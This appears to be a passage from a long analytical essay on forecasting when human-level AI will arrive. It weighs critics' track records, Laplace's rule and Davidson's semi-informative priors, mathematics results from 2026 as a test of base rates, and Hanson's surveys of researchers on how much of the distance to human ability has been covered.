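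Smooth improvement across many model sizes is much better evidence than a single impressive demonstration, and the optimists of the 1960s had nothing like it. It gives a reason to think the method will still work at the next size up. But a model could keep getting better at predicting text without ever acquiring some ability that human-level AI needs.

### What recent critics think is missing

Mitchell thinks the old pattern continued with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. People called the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and the language model GPT-3 steps toward something much more general. She argues that such systems lack common sense and the abstract concepts they would need to apply what they have learned to new situations. One of her reasons is that neural networks learn shortcuts, which are statistical associations that give the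 correct answer for the wrong reason. A system can therefore outscore people on a reading comprehension test without comprehending what it reads in any general way. She left open whether more layers and more training data would be enough to fix these problems.

Her paper begins with three long-promised technologies that had proved much harder to build than expected: self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions. By 2026, conversational companions are widespread and passengers pay to ride in driverless cars, but housekeeping robots have still not arrived. She also expected the cycle of AI springs and winters to continue, but so far no winter has followed.

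In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. They argue that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Passing the bar exam is weak evidence that a model can do a lawyer's job. Even good products spread slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Electric motors took decades to raise factory productivity much because owners first had to reorganise their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if the methods improve quickly. In a follow-up later in 2025, they explained that by "normal" they did not mean unimportant.

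The lack of large economic effects so far is only weak evidence for the argument. The essay is less than two years old, and many people who expect human-level AI in 2027 or 2028 would not have expected large effects by now either. The essay is also mainly about how long the economy takes to change, so someone could agree with all of it and still think that a company will soon have human-level AI in its laboratory.

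Brooks (2026) argues in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that the missing step is accounting for a robot's physical body. He says the methods now used to train robots ignore the forces and inertia of real machines and treat robots as "apps with legs and arms". He reviews his 2018 predictions every year, so he is one of the few sceptics whose record anyone can check.

### Brooks's predictions for cars and robots

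These are the 2018 predictions that bear most directly on AI, apart from the care and delivery robots already described:

| What Brooks predicted in 2018 | His date | What had happened by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 or later | Five cities in 2025, with ten planned for 2026 |
| A driverless taxi that goes anywhere within part of one city | 2032 or later | Waymo has offered something close since about 2024 |
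| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models took off in 2023 |
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context | On sale in 2025 | Fluent agents on sale, but Brooks thinks their memory falls short |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 or later | None |

Brooks predicted the progress of driverless cars far better than the industry did. He keeps a list of twenty predictions that executives had made about self-driving cars as of 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his account none had come true. His own forecast about fifty cities is safe. To prove it wrong, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, would have to go from ten cities to fifty in 2027, and Brooks has not heard the company say it will try.

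Brooks's prediction for a taxi that goes anywhere within part of a city has done worse. In his note for January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like what he had described, eight years earlier than he had predicted. He doesn't count it as a miss, because people still help the cars remotely and because the cars won't stop in some places where human drivers would. He has good evidence that the help matters. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 to do things like close a door that a passenger left open. It took its cars off freeways in May 2026 and again in November.

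In 2018 people did mean a car that needed no remote help, so Brooks's reading is legitimate. But he has relaxed the definition for his fifty-city prediction, and now counts a service with remote helpers. If he did the same for his prediction about a taxi that goes anywhere, one of the two would be clearly right and the other wrong by about eight years. Under the strict definition, both still hold. Waymo already had around 1,800 cars in five cities by August 2025, and most of its passengers would probably use the relaxed definition.

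The language-model entry is also less of a success than it looks. Brooks correctly said that the next big thing would arrive in 2023 or later and would come from already published work. However, he was predicting something beyond deep learning, and large language models are deep learning on a much larger scale. He admits he had no idea it would be language models. He marks himself as too optimistic about conversational agents, which seems strict, since such agents already talked well and some could keep notes from one conversation to the next.

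His worst miss came a few months before the list, in a September 2017 essay (Brooks 2017). He wrote that no program could understand a one-page computer program as well as a student one month into a first programming class, and used this to argue that AI was a long way from writing better AI. His claim about programs is now completely out of date. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues 2026), a paper by Google researchers, mentions AI's gold-medal performance at the world finals of the top university programming contest. Brooks himself wrote in January 2026 that coding assistants had made real progress, though he called the field narrow.

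So Brooks has been right about robots, partly right about cars and wrong about programming. A warning in his 2017 essay helps to explain this. People infer from how a person does one task what else that person can do, and Brooks warns against judging machines in the same way. The inference can fail in both directions. A machine that writes good software may be unable to help someone out of bed, and the lack of a robot that could do that was a poor guide to how soon machines would write good software.

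The format also makes Brooks's record look a little better than it is. A "no earlier than" prediction comes true if nothing happens, and fails only when the forecaster was too pessimistic. Of the seven predictions that Brooks marked correct early in 2026, four are about parking bans, electric cars and space tourism. Only the other three, about the fifty cities and the two kinds of robot, are very informative about AI.

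### Marcus's predictions and bets

Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has criticised deep learning for years, thinks that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules before they can reason reliably. He has made many predictions, and most of those about the near future have been right. In December 2022 he correctly predicted that OpenAI's GPT-4, then unreleased, would still make things up and would not be general intelligence. For 2025, he correctly predicted that nobody would build general intelligence that year, that models would go on inventing facts, that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce, that driverless cars would stay in a modest number of cities, and that no company would release a household robot remotely as capable as the one in the cartoon *The Jetsons*. He also predicted that AI agents would be unreliable except perhaps in very narrow uses, which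 was broadly right, although coding was a large exception.

Marcus has done much worse at predicting the limits of the methods. In March 2022 he published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and deep learning has since produced most of the abilities that people now argue about. In 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, forecast that AI would match the best graduate students in mathematics within a year, which Marcus called "pure fantasy". It is debatable whether AI fully met that standard within the year, but the open problems it had solved by October 2026 go beyond what anyone expects of a graduate student. Schmidt also forecast that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within the same year, and that did not happen.

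Two of Marcus's bets are still open. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet that AI would manage no more than two of five tasks by the end of 2029. The tasks were to follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn mathematicians' written proofs into a form a computer can check. In 2024 he made a similar bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. For Brundage to win, AI must manage eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027.

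Marcus looks likely to lose the task about proofs, because Kelly and colleagues mention a version of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, among AI's recent results. He looks likely to win the one about cooking, for the reasons Brooks gives. Much of the rest depends on how strictly one reads "reliably".

### Easy questions that the best models still get wrong

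Marcus often argues from elementary mistakes, which the best models still make. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as one asking for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants to check whether a model that got one right also got the others right.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and across the variants in a family of questions, the five averaged 86%, and the best reached 92%. Yet given several chances, they could solve something in every family. This suggests that they mostly have the abilities the questions require but don't use them reliably.

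Part of the drop occurs because errors compound. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each of four independent answers gets all four right only 0.97^4 ≈ 89% of the time. Over twenty such steps, with no chance to notice and fix an error, it succeeds 54% of the time. So a small error rate can matter a lot in long pieces of work, though models that check their own work can do better than these figures.

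But visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than on text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses. These results support Mitchell's point, taken from the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, that what people do without effort, such as making sense of what they see, tends to be hardest for machines.

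The test exaggerates the weakness somewhat, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This removed the questions that the models never missed. The models are also improving. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the test in the preceding six months.

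How much this matters for a forecast depends on the definition of human-level AI. HLMI covers every task, so its date depends on the abilities that improve last, and proving hard theorems brings it closer only if the same methods also fix machines' poor vision and dexterity. If the definition covers only desk work, dexterity doesn't matter, and poor vision matters only for jobs that involve looking at things.

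## Base rates from the years without human-level AI

A forecaster can ignore the failed predictions and the programs behind them, and count only how long people have tried to build human-level AI. Researchers have been trying since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 and haven't succeeded. An eighteenth-century formula converts those years of failure into a probability of success.

### Each year as a trial

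One model treats each calendar year as a trial that either produces human-level AI or doesn't, with the same unknown chance of success, *p*, every year. The share of past years that succeeded is useless as an estimate of *p* because it is zero, which would mean that human-level AI can never arrive.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace faced a similar problem when he asked how sure someone who has seen the sun rise every day can be that it will rise tomorrow. He began by treating every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the yearly chance is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Averaging this over all values of *p* from 0 to 1 gives

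1 / (n + 1)

In the same way, the chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1 / (n + m + 1). Dividing this by 1 / (n + 1) gives the chance that the next *m* years all fail, given that the first *n* did: (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success in the next *m* years is whatever remains:

m / (n + m + 1)

For next year alone, *m* is 1 and the chance is 1 / (n + 2). Mathematicians call this Laplace's rule of succession.

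In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI since 1956, so the rule gave a chance of 16 / (64 + 16 + 1) = 16/81, or about 20%, that AGI would arrive in the 16 years to the end of 2036.

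The formula gives even odds when *m* equals *n* + 1. In 2020, that point was 65 years away, in 2085. If AGI still hasn't arrived at the end of 2026, that point will be 71 years away, in 2097. So someone who uses Laplace's rule will always expect to wait about as long as people have already waited.

The rule works badly at the start of a project. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide by a research group that studies AI trends, points out that the rule would have given the people at Dartmouth a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years, which was more optimistic than even I. J. Good's forecast. The rule also gave the actual record of 64 failures in a row a chance of only 1/65.

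### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson kept the idea of trials and replaced Laplace's assumptions with four inputs that a forecaster can choose.

The first-trial probability is the chance of success in the first year. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2, which is the rule's main fault. The rule starts with one virtual success and one virtual failure, as if both had been seen before the real trials began. A forecaster who is more confident in the starting estimate can assume more of both, which makes the estimate fall more slowly as failures accumulate. In Epoch AI's example, the first-trial probability is 1/100 and the first 100 trials fail. With one virtual success, the chance for the next trial falls to 1/200, but with ten it falls only to 1/110.

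The other two inputs are the start date, which excludes earlier failures, and the definition of a trial, which does not have to be a year.

Davidson mostly uses one virtual success. In that case the formula is simple. Let *F* be 1 divided by the first-trial probability, so that a probability of 1/300 means *F* = 300. The chance of success in the next *m* trials after *n* failures is

m / (F + n + m − 1)

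With *F* = 2 this is Laplace's rule. With *F* = 300 the chance of AGI by 2036 was 16 / (300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379, or about 4%.

Setting *F* to 300 gives exactly the same answer as using Laplace's rule and adding 298 imaginary failed years to the 64 real ones. Most of the "evidence" in Davidson's 4% is therefore his prior opinion that AGI is hard. The table works the formula through for several values:

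| First-trial probability | First 16 years, no failures yet | By 2036, after 64 failures (end of 2020) | By 2036, after 70 failures (end of 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% | 8% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 9% | 6% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Sixty-four years of failure greatly lower the estimate of someone who began with Laplace's optimism, but barely change the estimate of someone who began at 1/300. This limits the argument from failure quite severely. Davidson concludes that anyone who gave AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 must have thought, before AI research began, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. They may have had good reasons for thinking so, but the record of failure can't be one, because it came later.

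The record of failures is also weak evidence about which first-trial probability to start from. Sixty-four failures had a 61% chance of happening if that probability was 1/100 and a 94% chance if it was 1/1000, which favours the lower value by only about three to two.

The last column shows that the method leaves out progress in AI. The 1/300 estimate for 2036 fell from 4.2% in 2020 to 2.6% in 2026, although AI improved enormously in those years, because the only new evidence the formula uses is that AGI did not arrive. Davidson offered his numbers as a starting point to be revised with other evidence, so the fall doesn't contradict his approach. But someone who quotes them as a forecast in 2026 is ignoring most of what has happened since he published them.

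### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Because the first-trial probability matters more than anything else, Davidson tried to estimate it from four reference classes: about ten ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build, potentially transformative technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020, past inventions that changed the nature of work, and famous mathematical conjectures, for which he looked at how long they took to resolve.

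Very few projects succeed in their first year, so nobody can measure a first-year success rate directly. Davidson instead considered how many succeed over a longer period and worked backwards. If, hypothetically, one in seven comparable projects succeeded within fifty years, then 50 / (*F* + 49) = 1/7, so *F* would be 301. If half of them did, *F* would be 51. Nobody could distinguish those two rates with much confidence from a dozen or so examples, especially since someone has to decide which examples to include.

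Davidson favoured a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and thought values below 1/3000 or above 1/50 would be difficult to defend. He acknowledges how subjective these judgements are.

### Researchers and computing power as trials

A year in which a few dozen people work on AI is a smaller attempt than a year in which many thousands do. Davidson therefore tried two other definitions of a trial, a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI and a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system so far. Because 1.01^70 is about 2, doubling either quantity counts as about 70 trials.

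He derived the first-trial probabilities for these definitions from the yearly one, and got these chances of AGI by 2036:

| What counts as a trial | First-year chance 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 | 1/100, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The estimates rise because Davidson expected both inputs to grow quickly, which packs an unusually large number of trials into the years before 2036. He assumed, for example, that the number of AI researchers would grow by 11% a year. Once the total of researcher-years grows at the same pace, each calendar year holds about ten trials. (Part of the rise in the computing row has another cause. Its 1/300 and 1/100 columns give half their weight to a later start date, when people could first afford as much computation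 as it takes to run a human brain.)

His overall estimate combines the three definitions, each with a starting weight of 30%, and leaves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. With these weights, the three estimates for 2036 (4%, 8% and 15%) combine to 8.1%. After some further adjustments, including one for how well each version had predicted the failures so far, his central estimate was still about 8%. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1% and 18%. His central estimate for 2100 was 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%.

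Davidson also assumed that spending on computation would reach $1 billion by 2036 and then stop rising. Companies have almost certainly passed that figure already, so many of the trials he expected by 2036 have happened and, by his way of counting, failed.

### Months instead of years, and a first trial that nobody could win

Under Laplace's rule, switching from yearly to monthly trials makes little difference after 64 years without AGI. The chance of AGI in the next 16 years is 19.8% with yearly trials and 20.0% (192/961) with monthly trials. Epoch AI warns that the answer could change a lot if a trial were a day instead of a year, and trial length did matter that much at the start. In 1956, monthly trials would have given a 12/13 chance of AGI in the first year, against 1/2 with yearly trials.

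In Davidson's formula, the choice of time unit doesn't affect the forecast if the forecaster converts the first-trial probability to match. A chance of 1/300 for the first year corresponds to 1/3589 for the first month. With that value, the chance by 2036 is 192/4548, which equals 16/379, the same as with yearly trials. This conversion requires the forecaster to first fix the chance over some real length of time, such as a year.

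Nobody could have built AGI on the computers of 1957, so a model in which the chance of AGI was the same in 1957 as in 2027 is plainly false, and it is fair to question whether a "first trial" means anything. Davidson agrees that the model isn't literally true, but he replies that forecasters can ignore the trials and treat the formula as a claim about how much total effort AGI will take. With *F* = 300, the claim is that AGI has about even odds of arriving within the first 300 years and about a one in seven chance of arriving within the first fifty. People can debate that claim without mentioning a first trial. Davidson also tried a version in which researchers must reach several separate goals. This lowered the chance of AGI in the early decades but left the estimate for 2036 about the same.

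This reply justifies the formula, but the formula still ignores progress. Epoch AI says one weakness is that the near-term estimates were too high, because anyone in 2022 could see that AI was nowhere near doing everything people do. The method also barely responds to small changes in the goal. AI Impacts' survey respondents put HLMI and full automation of labor 69 years apart, but someone counting years of failure since 1956 would have little reason to give them different dates.

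The start date matters little if the first-trial probability is low. Counting from 2000 instead of 1956 raises Laplace's estimate for 2036 from 20% to 43%, but with a first-trial probability of 1/300, the estimate only rises from 4.2% to 4.8%. A very early start date causes a different problem. If people have been trying to automate thought since ancient times, the model counts a year of antiquity as much as a year today. Davidson addresses this by giving early years less weight, in line with world population or the rate of economic growth at the time.

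### Choosing the reference class

Robin Hanson, who reviewed the full report for Davidson, used the three earlier booms of interest in AI as his reference class. If each boom is a trial, Laplace's rule gives the current one a 1/(3 + 2) chance, or 20%, of ending in human-level AI. That is far higher than the figure Hanson has in mind, and he could fairly object that nobody should have given the first boom a 50% chance, as the rule does. But a different starting chance would have to be justified by something other than the three failed booms.

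Davidson's classes are open to objections too. His list of ambitious but feasible technologies leaves out infeasible ones, and he can correct for that only with a separate guess about whether AGI is possible. Inventions that changed the nature of work are all successes, so they show how often such inventions appear but not what share of attempts failed. One could also choose technologies that were already earning money and receiving rapidly growing investment. That class would probably give a much higher first-trial probability, and it's hard to say it would be a worse class for AI in 2026.

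Davidson calls his approach an "outside view". Three months after he published it, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued in *Taboo "Outside View"* that people should stop using the phrase and name the specific method they mean. The phrase originally meant forecasting from a reference class, a method supported by evidence from psychology and forecasting tournaments. By 2021, Kokotajlo wrote, people also used it for trend extrapolation, deferring to experts, distrusting whatever sounds strange, and much else. These other uses had gained the original method's good reputation without anyone showing that they worked.

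This criticism seems right, and it partly applies to Davidson's report. The report contains a base rate for ambitious technologies, a rule for revising it after failures, projections of research and computing power, and weights he set by intuition. Only the base rate is an outside view in the original sense. A base rate depends largely on the choice of reference class, so using one still requires judgement. Davidson doesn't claim otherwise, but people who quote an outside view in conversation often seem to.

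### Open problems in mathematics as a test

Nobody can check a base rate for AGI until AGI arrives. Open problems in mathematics resemble AGI in some useful ways. People try to solve a problem for decades, fail every year until they succeed, and don't know beforehand how hard it is. Unlike AGI, open problems are numerous, and many were solved in 2026.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. By the end of 2025 mathematicians had gone 166 years without a proof, so Laplace's rule put the chance of one in 2026 at 1/168, or about 0.6%. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations that maintain the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical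 library certified the proof the next day.

One such case proves little, because Laplace's rule would predict about one solution a year among 168 problems of that age. The Riemann hypothesis is also a natural example only because somebody has just proved it.

A fixed list of problems makes a better test. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

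The older rate was therefore at most 31 problems solved in 34 years, or slightly under one a year. At that rate, six months should bring less than half a solution, but the actual number was at least seventy times as high. Even at the record year's pace, six months would have brought only two solutions.

Up to 2025, a problem on the list had a chance of about 1% a year or less of being solved, which is close to what Laplace's rule gives for a problem that has been open for a century or more. Forecasts using this base rate would have been roughly right for more than thirty years and then badly wrong within a few months.

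However, the 32 solutions should count as one large failure of the method rather than 32 independent ones. The model treats each problem as having its own fixed chance of being solved, but most of these were probably solved because AI had become much better at research mathematics. Something similar happened with the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Mathematicians solved one in the first 25 years. Then an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, in 88 hours according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), and the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later.

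The lists themselves were of little use as a warning. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) used the rate of solutions on several existing lists as a crude measure, and concluded only that an acceleration in mathematics was likely but hard to benchmark. Such counts also depend on who is paying attention. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a website devoted to the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős went from "open" to "solved" during 2024 and the first eight months of 2025. For some of them, somebody had only noticed a solution that was already years old. Counts of the most-discussed problems in mathematics are probably less affected, because their solutions rarely go unnoticed.

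There was better evidence outside the lists. Djbinder notes that in mid-2025 AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Then on October 6, 2026, OpenAI published a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis itself. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that a proof of the hypothesis has to show that certain numbers, the zeros of Riemann's function, all lie on the centre line of a strip. Until then mathematicians had excluded the zeros from only a sliver at the strip's edges, and the new result excluded them from a quarter of its width. The full proof came six weeks later. A person applying Laplace's rule in October would still have put the chance of a proof in 2026 at 0.6% or less, because the formula doesn't account for partial progress.

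Mathematics is an unusually favorable example for people who want to dismiss base rates. A computer can check proofs, so an AI can make thousands of inexpensive attempts. Developers can't do that when building a robot to care for elderly people. For that goal, "it didn't happen last year, so it probably won't this year" has been a good forecast so far.

### Counting effort instead of years

A constant-rate model counts 1926 and 2026 as equivalent trials, though far fewer people were working on mathematics in 1926 and none of them had an AI. The obvious fix is to count effort instead of calendar years, as Davidson did with researcher-years and computing power.

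Under Laplace's rule for effort, if the units are small, the chance that another *m* units will succeed after *n* units without success is about m / (n + m). A year that adds 1% to all previous effort has about a 1% chance, and a year that doubles the total has a 50% chance. For the rule to explain why 32 of the 100 problems were solved in six months, *m* would have to be about 0.47 times *n*, so AI would have had to put nearly half as much effort into those problems in six months as people had in their entire history.

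Whether that happened depends on how one measures effort. OpenAI's October release covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given its model. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computation, which they very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

Suppose mathematicians had already spent a million dollars' worth of time on each problem. This is a guess, but it is only several years of one person's salary. Another $1,000 would add 0.1% to the total, so the repaired rule would give each problem about a 0.1% chance of being solved. OpenAI's model fully solved about 234 of the 4,000, or nearly 6%. With effort measured in money, the rule's estimate is too low by a factor of about sixty, and a larger guess about past spending would make the error worse.

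Counting attempts instead gives a base rate of about 9%, or 372 results from 4,000 problems. But Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI's earlier announcement gave a rate of 45%, so a forecaster would again have to choose which set of problems to use. OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed to solve, and the three-hour average covers only the results it published. Nobody can work out the chance of success per unit of effort without knowing how much computation went into the failures.

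Davidson's framework offers another repair, moving the start date. If AI's serious attempt on the Riemann hypothesis began in 2025, there had been one failure by the end of that year, and Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/3 for success in 2026 instead of 1/168. But a forecaster who moved the start date to 2025 must already have believed that AI had changed what was possible in mathematics, and the higher probability, though impressive in hindsight, would come entirely from that belief.

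Counting effort gets the direction right, because a problem's chance of being solved in a given year should rise when people put much more effort into it each year. A calendar-year model can't allow for that. But the forecaster also needs to know how much of the old kind of effort a unit of the new kind is worth, and in mathematics nobody knew that until the results came in.

The same difficulty now affects estimates for AGI. Davidson's count of researcher-years assumed human researchers, but AI systems now do part of the work. If AI systems contributed as much in one year as everyone has since 1956, the total would double, and that year would count as 70 trials instead of about ten. If they mostly produced work that human researchers had to redo, the year would count as hardly more than ten.

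## Estimating how much of the distance has been covered

Counting past effort does not measure how close that effort has brought researchers to human-level AI. In a survey he began in 2012, Robin Hanson tried to estimate this by asking experienced researchers how far their own subfield of AI had moved toward human ability.

### Hanson's question and the answers

Hanson was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he presented a paper at a conference on probabilistic methods in AI, his old subject. The demonstration that most impressed him was of a program that wrote sentences about simple videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of its 2,247 sentences true, and thought 7.9% described an important event in the video.

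Hanson (2012), in *AI Progress Estimate*, guessed that over the previous twenty years his area had covered 5–10% of the distance from its starting point to human ability, without noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years and keeps up the same pace, the whole journey takes 20/*f* years, and the time left is

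20/f − 20

An answer of 5% implies 400 years in total, with 380 remaining, while 10% implies 200 in total, with 180 remaining. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe a great many centuries.

He went on putting the question to researchers he met until 2017. He wanted them to judge each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can define an area so that it contains the successes. The last two columns of this table apply his arithmetic to some of the answers:

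| Asked | Researcher | Subfield | Covered in 20 years | Years left at that pace | Covered by 2026 at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 | 8.5% |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 | 17% |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 | 33% |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Over 1,980 | Under 2% |
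| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 | Under 2% |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | 180 | 15% |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | 380 | 7.5% |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 | Under 1% |

Kautz and another researcher, Boi Faltings, also told Hanson that computers had reached human level in constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in timetabling) twenty years earlier. The answers range from "already there" to more than four thousand years, so a forecaster has to decide how many subfields must reach human level before AI as a whole counts as human-level.

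The sample is about fifteen people. Open Philanthropy's review of expert surveys gives "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress" as an example of a group not selected by objective criteria.

### Dividing by a small number

Most trend extrapolations start from something people can measure, such as computing power or test scores. Hanson's starts from a researcher's impression of how much of the distance to human ability has been covered, although nobody knows how much work the whole distance will take. The forecast divides by that fraction, so small differences matter a great deal. A researcher who says 4% instead of 5% adds a hundred years to the forecast, and it's hard to believe that anyone can tell the two apart.

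Hanson knows that the same researchers, asked directly, give much earlier dates, typically forty or fifty years away. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he defended his projection by arguing that people who think about something distant and abstract rely on simple theories, neglect messy details, and so become overconfident. Someone who has worked on hard problems in one area for twenty years, he said, will remember everything that still doesn't work when asked about them. He added that the projection is relevant only while the field keeps similar problems, tools and people.

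He also argued that progress should be steady, because most innovation consists of many small improvements and a few larger ones, and he thinks computer science is no exception. If so, a goal that is two centuries away on average has far less than a 1-in-200 chance of arriving next year, because people would first have to make most of the small improvements. The chance would be 1 in 200 if it were the same every year.

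This is a sensible argument for asking about particulars. But a researcher can know the obstacles in a field without knowing whether one new method will remove many of them at once, and the veterans gained their experience in decades when that rarely happened.

### Why the medians run from 24 to 372 years

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies the same division to Hanson's answers and to a larger 2016 survey that asked machine learning researchers how far their area had come since they started working in it. For Hanson's sample the median is 372 years from 2020. Mitchell's answer gives the same figure, which is 400 years minus the 20 already past and the 8 between 2012 and 2020. The 2016 survey gives 36 years.

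| Answers used | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | 372 |
| 2016 survey, all 107 usable answers | 36 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field (8 people) | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the field (38 people) | 86 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field (69 people) | 24 |
| 2016 survey, answers about machine learning as a whole | 32 |
| 2016 survey, answers about narrower subfields | 44 |

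The 372 and the 32 come from different surveys of different people, so the 32 is not part of Hanson's data. Much of the gap comes from differences in the respondents' experience. Hanson spoke only to people with twenty years in their field. When AI Impacts filtered the 2016 answers the same way, at his suggestion, the median rose from 36 years to 142.

Whether respondents answered about all of machine learning or a narrower area matters less. Those who answered about the whole field implied an earlier date, which is odd because the field can hardly reach human level before its parts do. AI Impacts also reports 69 broad answers and 70 narrow ones out of 107, so at least one of those figures is wrong.

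Veterans and newcomers to a field can accurately report the progress they have seen and still imply very different dates for human-level AI. Suppose a field covers 1% of the distance in fifteen years and another 4% in the next five. A researcher who was there throughout reports 5% in twenty years, which leaves 380 years to go. One who joined five years ago reports 4% in five years, which leaves about 119. The newcomer's estimate is better if the faster pace continues, and the veteran's is better if it was a temporary burst. AI Impacts also says that newcomers may overestimate the progress they have seen.

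Reports of acceleration favour the newcomers. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress in their subfield was speeding up. Of the nine people in Hanson's sample whose views on pace are known, four saw acceleration, three saw none and two saw a slowdown. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* mentions only one report of acceleration in its summary, but its table lists four. All four date from 2014 or later, and the three researchers who dated the change put its start in 2011 or later. Deep learning took off at about that time, and a twenty-year average mostly hides such a recent change.

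### What a constant pace would require

While progress kept a constant pace, the computing power available for AI research grew roughly a thousandfold over the twenty years that Hanson's first respondents looked back on. If a thousandfold increase covered 5% of the distance, the remaining 95% would take nineteen more such increases, or a factor of 10^57.

A more careful version of the sum separates money from prices. Suppose spending on the largest training run grows with the world economy, at 3.5% a year, and the price of computation keeps falling tenfold every 7.7 years. Over 372 years:

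- spending grows by a factor of more than 10^5
- computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 10^48
- computation for the largest run grows by a factor of more than 10^53

OpenAI's GPT-3, the frontier language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train, so the largest run in 2392 would use more than 10^76. At the minimum energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information at room temperature, all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth could power only about 10^55 erasures. Evolution produced human intelligence with far less energy than that, so human-level AI can't need 10^76 operations. Even the 142 years implied by the veterans in the 2016 survey would mean a run of about 10^43 operations, which is physically possible but enormous.

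Researchers judging how far AI has come are most likely to go wrong in their choice of scale. A dollar invested at 10% a year takes about 217 years to become a billion dollars and only 24 more to become ten billion. Someone watching the balance reach a billion would see that it was a tenth of the way to ten billion, and might expect to wait another two thousand years. Animal intelligence may have developed in a similar way. Chimpanzee brains are well within a factor of ten of ours in size, and evolution took more than 99% of its time to produce them, but few people would call a chimpanzee 90% of the way to human ability. If most of the visible ability comes from the last few increases in resources, experts will report tiny percentages until shortly before AI reaches human level.

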